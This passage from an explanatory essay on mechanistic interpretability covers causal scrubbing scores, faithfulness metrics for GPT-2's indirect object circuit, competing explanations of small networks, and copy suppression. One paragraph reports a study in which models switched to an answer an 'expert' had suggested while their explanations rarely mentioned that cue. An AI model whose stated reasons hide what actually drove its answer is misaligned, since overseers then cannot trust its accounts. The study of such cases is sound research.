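| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

A scrubbed loss of 1.22 is worse than a constant guess would achieve. Only 26% of the sequences are balanced, so a program that ignores its input and always gives a 26% chance of balance has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573.

On the scale above, that program would recover (4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or about 87%. This is higher than the 84% and 72% that the two hypotheses recovered, even though the program contains no information about how the model works.

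This can happen because the baseline loss, 4.30, is much worse than the 0.573 that comes from guessing by the base rate alone. The model is extremely confident, and when its outputs are paired with shuffled answers, about 39% of the pairs disagree. Each disagreement adds about 11 to the loss, as if the model had given the true answer a probability of one in 60,000. A hypothesis can therefore close most of the gap between 4.30 and zero and still leave a loss above 0.573.

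The researchers chose this baseline because they wanted to explain the model's particular confident guesses, which a cautious constant guess does not do. The scrubbed model also still carries information about the brackets. It is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high because it remains confident when it is wrong, and one defence of the result is that rescaling its confidence would probably bring the loss well below the constant guess's. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it means that a score of 72% cannot be read as "72% explained".

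### Scoring a circuit

Causal scrubbing requires a claim about what each part computes. Many researchers test the weaker claim that a certain circuit carries out a task, by ablating everything outside the circuit. The most studied example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the paper calls the task indirect object identification.

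The circuit has 26 attention heads. It finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this to steer the "name mover" heads' attention away from "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong.

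Wang and colleagues measured performance as the difference between the model's logits for the two names. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Let *F*(*M*) be this difference for the whole model. *F*(*C*) is the difference when only the circuit *C* works normally and every other head outputs its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. They scored the circuit on three criteria.

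Faithfulness requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them. A circuit with just one would be perfectly faithful, but disabling that mechanism in both the circuit and the model would break only the circuit. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit *C*, the difference in task performance between the circuit and the model *M* after removing *K*, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|, should therefore be small.

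Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. A head *v* passes if there is some set *K* of other heads such that removing *v* makes a large difference once *K* has been removed.

GPT-2 small has spare mechanisms. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They included eight of these backup heads in their circuit. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. This was closer than the full circuit came, so a test of faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups such as the name movers, showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

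The full circuit passed those tests but failed a harder one. A search for the heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. In the minimality test, every head changed performance by at least 1% of its original level. All these scores were measured with the model's neurons intact. Wang and colleagues did not study the neurons in detail, though disabling every layer of neurons after the first made the model unable to do the task.

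Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later tested it with a form of causal scrubbing. The circuit retained 50% of the logit difference, and 22% when the test also restricted which paths through the neurons counted. Results varied so much between prompts that the standard deviations were larger than the means. Most of the fall from 87% probably occurred because causal scrubbing uses activations from other sentences, which do more damage than average activations, and because it blocks indirect routes by which information could still reach a head in the original test. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the 87% had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

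### The same circuit under different ablations

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) varied the test while keeping the indirect object circuit fixed. Some combinations of reasonable-looking choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below zero. Ablating the connections between heads gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole heads. Scores were lower when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other sentences rather than with averages. They were also lower when heads were ablated at every token position rather than only where they are inactive in the circuit. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which specified both connections and positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

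The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Scoring each prompt first gave substantially higher scores. It also produced a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, which happens when the model's own difference on a prompt is close to zero. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely among ordinary prompts too, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

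Part of this instability arises because researchers often don't specify what the task includes. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights a program generated from a known algorithm. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the connection appear irrelevant, but replacing it with zero destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the right circuit and to search for it, three automatic methods all found it perfectly.

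The choice of replacement activations also affects what the test measures in GPT-2 small. Averaging activations over similar sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the resulting circuit explains only which name the model picks. Setting activations to zero would also test how the model knows that a name comes next. Neither method is correct in general, and a score means little unless the researchers say which they used.

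In *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace a component's output with the constant value that does the least damage. They report that this identifies the components behind factual recall better than earlier methods. A stricter test could instead use the replacement values that do the most damage.

### Does a circuit hold on other versions of the task?

A circuit with a stable score may still describe only the sentences used to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 32 versions of the tasks, which changed the complexity, the grammar or the subject matter but kept the rule for the right answer. For indirect object identification, for example, they used sentences with three people instead of two,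 or in the passive voice. They found a circuit for each version automatically and scored it by

(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the logit difference, *G* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit and ∅ is the model with everything ablated.

Of 136 pairs of versions, only 43 had circuits that worked on each other's sentences. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other's sentences, and in 7 pairs neither did. One of the largest drops was in a task where the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of a box. A circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

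Results varied widely by task. Circuits for completing repeated sequences, the behaviour behind induction, transferred both ways in all nine pairs. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs transferred only one way and one did not transfer at all. This suggests that the model has no single mechanism for every sentence of this kind, though the circuits tested are not the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

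The problem may be somewhat less severe than the counts suggest. Rai and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the loss of faithfulness exceeded the random variation in their scores, so some failures may be small. Transfer in only one direction would also be expected if a harder version used the mechanism of an easier one plus something extra. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

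A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1. Circuits found for each task separately had done badly on the other task, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the specialised ones. But 98% of its connections appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits, so it was largely a combination of them. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model handles both tasks the same way. To avoid this mistake, Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter to them before looking for circuits.

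### How a bad explanation can pass

The easiest way for an explanation to pass the test is to claim very little. The hypothesis "the whole model computes whether the brackets are balanced" permits only swaps between sequences with the same answer, so it recovers 100% of the loss but describes no mechanism. *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges in its appendix that a lookup table of the model's outputs would pass too. It replies that the test is designed to check whether a given explanation is faithful, and that someone has to judge separately whether the explanation is specific enough. The induction researchers made such a judgement when they preferred a hypothesis that recovered 86% of the loss to one that recovered 91%.

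An explanation that claims a great deal can also go untested. If a part of the model supposedly responds to a property that only one input in the dataset has, no other input with that property can be swapped in to test the claim.

A more serious problem is that a false hypothesis can pass because its errors cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with a program that adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number is always 1 or −1. Because of the extra 2, the program's answer is always off by exactly 2. Now take the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number, which allows the test to replace it at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which lowers the answer by 2 and happens to make it correct. In the remaining quarter 1 replaces −1, and the error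 becomes 4. The average error is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2,

exactly what it was before, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

*Practical Pitfalls* recommends looking at individual inputs, where the errors of 0 and 4 would be obvious. One could also compare the scrubbed outputs with the model's original outputs instead of the correct answers. In this example, they would differ by 2 half the time. The developers of causal scrubbing chose to compare average losses because matching every output would require explaining the noise in the model's behaviour as well as its success. As a result, an explanation can leave out the model's mistakes without getting a lower score.

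Cancellation is most likely when a model performs badly, because a wrong hypothesis then has more room to improve some answers. In the same post, the test gave sensible results for a simple program that added four digits correctly. Across 24 hypotheses about the order of the additions, the loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

Ablation can also mislead by putting the model into states that it never reaches in normal use. If a part's activations form a ring when plotted on two axes, their average lies in the empty middle, where nothing in training determined what the model should do. The resulting damage may make an irrelevant part seem important. An important part can also seem irrelevant if a backup takes over when that part is ablated, as the backup name movers do. This self-repair also occurs in the later layers of larger models, including Llama-7B.

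Causal scrubbing reduces the problem by using only activations that the model produces. It can still combine activations from different inputs in ways that no single input would produce. Its developers accept that the inputs to different paths should keep some of their normal correlations, but are unsure which ones matter. A low score can therefore come from an unnatural combination or a false hypothesis.

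Finally, an intervention may have a large effect that has little to do with what the researcher thinks it changes. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Three models then gave that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, though their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. The paper then tests whether the models use the expert's choice internally when they explain themselves. In the most promising case, a pattern of activity predicted very accurately which answer the expert had named, and altering it changed the explanation more than altering a comparable random pattern did. But altering a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect was therefore not specific to the expert's choice, which the comparison with a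 random pattern would not have revealed.

### What a score is worth

The defenders of causal scrubbing do not dispute that false hypotheses can pass. In a reply to *Practical Pitfalls*, one of them describes the procedure as a way to compute a prediction from a hypothesis. The prediction is that all the permitted swaps will leave the average result unchanged, and this is sometimes true even when the hypothesis is false. To make it harder for false hypotheses to pass, *Causal Scrubbing* proposes letting an opponent make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. The opponent can then point out any important mechanism the explanation omits.

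People disagree more about failures. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, worried in a comment on the original post that the test is too strict a standard for whether a circuit is real. The counterargument is that if a model really had the claimed structure, it is hard to see how the claim could fail the test. This is persuasive when someone claims a complete explanation, but less so when they claim to have found the most important parts of a mechanism, which is closer to how Variengien came to regard the indirect object circuit.

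Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, wrote a few months after the original post that he most regretted having thought the numbers were easy to interpret. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. The lower scores they had found suggested partial correctness, and Shlegeris did not know whether such explanations were useful or too incomplete to be worth anything. In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size. The review recommended judging interpretability methods by whether they help with a practical task.

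Wang and colleagues had tried a small test of that kind. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also saw the heads that suppress "John" attending to the second "Mary", which their explanation did not cover because no sentence in their original data repeated both names.

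## Can different explanations fit the same model equally well?

When one explanation of a behaviour passes a test, rival explanations might pass it too. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that only one explanation passes a given test for a given behaviour. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively and found that several explanations passed at every stage of the process.

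### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One method checks that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (NAND), and outputs 1 if both checks pass. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and outputs 1 if either holds.

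Méloux and colleagues began the first search by testing every possible circuit in the network, deleting everything outside it and running what was left. Of these circuits, 85 got every answer right. The researchers then looked for the logic gates that the neurons in each of the 85 could be computing. A neuron often allows more than one reading. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if anything above 0.3 counts as "on", and AND if the threshold is 0.7. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

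The second search started with an algorithm and used a stricter test. Like causal scrubbing, the test replaces activations with those from another input, but the swap can change the value of one of the algorithm's variables, and the output should then change as the algorithm predicts. For example, the algorithm that uses OR and NAND outputs 1 when both are 1. For the inputs 0 and 0, OR is 0 and NAND is 1. If OR is given the value it has for the inputs 1 and 1, the output should be 1, even though XOR is 0 for both pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Méloux and colleagues tried only the two algorithms above and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that scored 100%, with at least one for each algorithm.

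The larger count, 45,543, overstates the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. A network with two working copies of a mechanism also contains at least two perfect circuits, each of which describes a real mechanism. The result of the second search is harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms passed a test meant to tell algorithms apart.

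### Do larger networks or harder tests help?

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that omitted at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for an algorithm.

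When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. A network trained on more tasks probably has less spare capacity for alternative circuits. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they might have fewer explanations for the same reason, but nobody has shown this. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can connect to any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any.

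Checking more inputs does not reliably show which explanation is best. In experiments from 2026, researchers trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons and again found several circuits that gave the right answer on all four clean inputs. Some had the same number of connections arranged differently, so choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the options to one. The researchers then compared the circuits with the full network on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1. The results for the two best circuits were still too close to tell which was better.

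They repeated the comparison on a network trained on almost noiseless inputs. This time the tests separated the leading circuits, but the ranking depended on the test, with one circuit doing better under noise and another on distant inputs. Training with so little noise had fixed the network's outputs at only four points, so its behaviour elsewhere was largely an accident of training, and the circuits diverged widely there. Under some noise, one circuit did the task better than the full network, so good task performance does not show that a circuit matches the network.

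### With a flexible enough translation, almost any algorithm fits

The swap test depends on a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually mix a layer's activations before assigning them to variables. A function φ, the alignment map, turns the activations *h* into the same number of new coordinates, and each variable gets its own block of these. To change a variable, the researchers compute φ(*h*), replace the variable's block with the block from another input, and apply the inverse of φ to get activations the network can continue from. They train φ to make the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions. If the match is good, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

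In most studies φ is linear, which in practice means that it only rotates or reflects the axes. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
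2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. By the second, different inputs produce different activations in a layer, so an unrestricted map φ can identify the input from its activations, compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables, and write each value into its block. After a swap, the inverse map can compute the algorithm's new answer and, by the third assumption, choose activations that make the network give that answer. The network therefore passes the test even though φ has carried out the algorithm.

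Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using the indirect object task in Pythia, a family of open language models. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving something is the first or the second of the two people introduced. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver is the second person, Kristi, so the answer is "Juana". With a flexible map φ, the algorithm scored 100% on untrained Pythia models with random weights. The theorem does not cover this case, because these models do not solve the task. The version with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most flexible map, the algorithm fitted the model almost perfectly from the start.

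The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. In another experiment, a small network took two pairs of vectors and output whether both pairs matched or both differed. One proposed algorithm, which began by copying the whole first vector, scored only about 50% even with a flexible map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their map's limited capacity, since the information seemed to be present in the network.

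### The Clock and the Pizza

Two networks that give the same answers can still differ in ways that tests detect. The standard example is modular addition, or clock-face arithmetic, which a small transformer had previously learned to do with a method based on waves. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Both algorithms place each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole multiple of 2π/59.

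The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires the network to multiply, because

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

and attention can do the multiplying. The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. So does the midpoint of 11 and 2, while the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in exactly the opposite direction. These pairs all add up to 1 on a clock, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas around the lines are the slices of the pizza. Finding the right slice requires absolute values but no multiplication, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, as in Olah's toy network.

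The midpoint method can't tell sums apart when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. The network compensates by using several circles on which the numbers appear in different orders. A Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and all of them right with six.

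This weakness shows up in the scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer *c*:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the second formula shrinks as the two numbers get closer to being opposite, so a Pizza network's confidence in the correct answer should depend on the distance between the numbers. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a quantity that is 0 when confidence depends only on that distance. This quantity was 0.17 for a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer.

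They also compared how an answer's score responds to small changes in each number's position. The two responses should be the same in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the positions, but generally differ in the Clock. Their similarity was 99.37% in the network with uniform attention and 33.36% in the one with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the uniform-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%, so someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have thought it mostly right.

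Later work disputes that the ordinary transformer uses the Clock. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons after the attention layer by the circle they use. They found the Pizza's midpoints in both kinds of network, including the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They also found that neither earlier measure always separates the two kinds of network, and that ordinary transformers vary widely on both. The 2023 tests therefore probably detected a difference of degree in how the networks handle the two inputs rather than two separate algorithms.

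One network, which received the two numbers' positions side by side instead of added together, did differ from the others. Its neurons kept the positions separate, which takes four dimensions instead of two, so it reaches the same answers through different intermediate states. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still consider it related to the others, because adding the two positions together turns its representation into the Pizza's.

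Whether two such networks use the same algorithm also depends on how much detail the comparison includes. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the Clock, the Pizza and simpler networks as versions of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every group. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to programs that implement the same search algorithm with different data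 structures, so that they share a method but differ in their code.

### Restricting what counts as a fit

The most direct reply to the theorem on causal abstraction is to restrict φ. With linear maps, the score on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, and approached 100% only at the end. This restriction therefore removes the absurd result for untrained models, but it is justified only if the model stores the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that some models store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear maps but admit that they cannot formally justify doing so. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may be learning part of the task.

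Testing φ on new kinds of input is a better safeguard because it does not require knowing how the model stores information. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, its accuracy was low. The map had learned facts about particular names, and an explanation of how the model finds the indirect object should not depend on those facts.

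These restrictions do little to reduce the number of explanations in the XOR results, where the translation already tied each variable to particular neurons. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. The completeness test for the indirect object circuit has a similar aim, and a test like it would probably reject many of the 85 circuits for omitting parts that the full network uses.

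### Does each network have one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single underlying explanation. They call it the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. A network can handle unseen data only by learning regularities in its training data, so it contains structure that an explanation can match. They defend the uniqueness of the ur-explanation with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it describes did not exist.

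This is a good reason to think that explanations can be wrong about a network, but a weaker one for thinking that only one can be right, because both methods of computing XOR account for the network's success. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation match the activations at each layer rules out more explanations. Deleting most of a network can change the activations in what remains, so the requirement would rule out some circuits that match only the outputs. It also gives researchers a clear way to decide between the Clock and the Pizza, by checking whether the network computes summed angles or midpoints. But it doesn't rule out either the OR or the AND reading of a single neuron, because both describe the same activations. The theorem on causal abstraction also still applies if researchers may translate the activations in any way they like before comparing them.

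Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not claim that one explanation is best for everyone, since readers differ in the concepts they already have and the precision they need.

### Several explanations for different purposes

Others doubt that an explanation needs to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are based on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

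This view fits the dispute about modular addition. The remainder scheme is enough to predict how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus, but predicting which sums the network will answer with the lowest confidence requires the Pizza's account of midpoints. The two explanations are compatible because one fills in details that the other leaves open.

The pragmatic view does not justify the perfect score on untrained Pythia models, because a map that fails on new names also fails to predict the model. It handles the XOR results better, but only for inputs and interventions on which the rival explanations agree. The circuits from the network trained without noise agreed on all four clean inputs but differed on others, so anyone using one to predict the network's response to a new input would need to know which circuit to trust.

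## Why must a model's quirks and errors be explained?

Rival explanations of a model often make the same predictions on the inputs it handles well, so its mistakes can help to tell them apart. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 953 right. The explanation "It does the task correctly" predicts the right answer every time, so it matches the model on 953 questions and misses all 47 errors. A rival explanation predicts 40 of the errors by describing the fault that causes them, and predicts the right answer everywhere else, so it matches the model on 993 questions.

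Scoring the accounts by task loss means comparing their predictions with the right answers. On that measure, "It does the task correctly" gets 1,000 out of 1,000, and the account that includes the fault gets only 960. When the predictions are compared with the model's own answers instead, the account that includes the fault scores higher, with 993 matches against 953.

Choosing an account whose task score equals the model's, instead of the one with the highest score, doesn't help much, because the account and the model could make different errors. If a model answers 953 of 1,000 questions correctly, an account could get the model's 47 errors right and 47 other questions wrong. It would have the same score as the model but would match its answers on only 906 questions.

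| Account | Right answers | Answers that match the model's |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 953 | 1,000 |
| "It does the task correctly" | 1,000 | 953 |
| The account that includes the fault | 960 | 993 |
| The account with 47 different errors | 953 | 906 |

An explanation can match a network's average loss without matching its outputs. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the original posts about causal scrubbing, a method that compares average losses. In the example, a network outputs sin(*x*) and the right answer is always 0, so its average squared error over a full cycle is ½. An explanation that outputs cos(*x*) has the same average error, so it recovers 100% of the loss. But the average squared difference between sin(*x*) and cos(*x*) is 1, so this explanation is further from the network's output than a constant 0 would be.

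The developers replied that comparing outputs would accept fewer false explanations but would still miss some omissions. If two parts of a network each output sin(*x*) and a third outputs −sin(*x*), an explanation that mentions only one of the sin(*x*) parts matches every output but omits the two parts that cancel. The reader expected the two kinds of score to converge as a model's loss approaches zero, so the choice between them would matter most for models that make many mistakes.

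### A network that had not learned the rule

A model's errors can also reveal that it never learned the task. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, published a small transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1. He challenged others to find the rule behind the training labels and how the network applied it. The network labelled 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs correctly and got about 180 wrong.

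Two researchers who worked on the challenge for about 24 hours concluded that the network had not learned the rule. On a grid with one square for each pair of numbers, the labels form shapes, and the network had mostly memorised those shapes in compressed form. It computes two totals, each the sum of a contribution from the first number and one from the second, and outputs 1 only if both are above certain thresholds. The researchers argued that nobody could read the original rule off the weights, because the weights did not contain it.

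In this case, the wrong account matches the model's outputs more often than the right one. The original rule agrees with the network on 98.6% of pairs, while the two totals, in the simplified form that the researchers plotted, agree on 91.5%. The evidence for the totals comes from interventions and from the network's errors. When the researchers randomised everything in the network that their account called irrelevant, accuracy fell only to 94.1%. They had also simplified the network by fixing its attention patterns, and predicted that this version would fail where one of the totals was close to its threshold. Its errors did occur there, whereas the original rule predicts no errors.

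Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". The solution does not explain why the network makes mistakes only near the curved edges of the shapes but handles a set of irregularly spaced stripes very well. Casper also thought the result weakened the hope that people could learn new facts about the world by examining trained networks. Even an excellent account of how this network works would not have told anyone the rule.

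### What the unexplained remainder may contain

The behaviour that an explanation leaves out can be small and still include what makes a component useful. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied a neuron that is active on French text. In a published dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues disagreed about how much the label "French neuron" explains. Buck Shlegeris, who had helped to develop causal scrubbing, suggested that the neuron might do "something inexplicable, but only in cases where the text is in French".

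Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on English text and ranges from 2 to 6 on French text, with an average of 4. The label "French" predicts 4 for every French word, so its errors range from −2 to 2. If the activation tends to be higher before a feminine noun, later layers may be using that difference. The label would then describe when the neuron is active but not what it contributes.

Greenblatt suspected something like this because a model may have many neurons that look roughly like French neurons, and they can't all be doing the same thing. Nanda agreed that there are several and that some matter far more than others. The original study also examined the neuron only on European Parliament proceedings, not on a broad collection of text. Nanda cited the neuron only as evidence that language models contain more structure than a random network would. It supports that claim, but nobody in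 the dialogue had evidence about what the remainder contains.

Studying a neuron on one kind of text has misled researchers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues chose a neuron in the last layer of the language model BERT and found that the sentences that activated it most shared a clear pattern. In another dataset, the same neuron's top sentences shared a different pattern. The neurons the researchers examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).

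According to the survey, a likely cause is that BERT's activations cluster by dataset. A classifier can tell from them, with high accuracy, which dataset a sentence came from. Each dataset therefore covers its own region of the possible activations, and the strongest examples in one region need not resemble those in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues still found some directions that kept their meaning across datasets, so BERT's activations are not meaningless. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Sentences that look like rare exceptions in one dataset may fit the neuron's main pattern in another.

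### Copy suppression

Some attention heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects make the right name less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), one of the most thorough accounts of a language model component, explains why by studying what one of these heads does on general web text.

Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Similarly, in the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head suppresses it. This works against the right answer here, but the head does it because suppressing predictions of earlier words reduces the model's loss on average.

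This also helps explain why ablating the name movers does so little damage. Once they stop predicting "Mary", the head has nothing to suppress, so the right answer recovers some of what it lost. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to this head and one other like it. The rest comes mainly from backup heads that work differently.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else it does. They let it attend only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly expected to come next, and each of these could only lower its own logit. They then compared the model's predictions with its original ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is 0 when the two are identical. The score is

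effect explained = 1 − *D*ᵣₑₛₜᵣᵢ꜀ₜₑd / *D*ₐbₗₐₜₑd,

where *D*ᵣₑₛₜᵣᵢ꜀ₜₑd is the average divergence with the head restricted in this way, and *D*ₐbₗₐₜₑd is the average divergence when its direct effect on the output is replaced with an average. The result was 76.9%.

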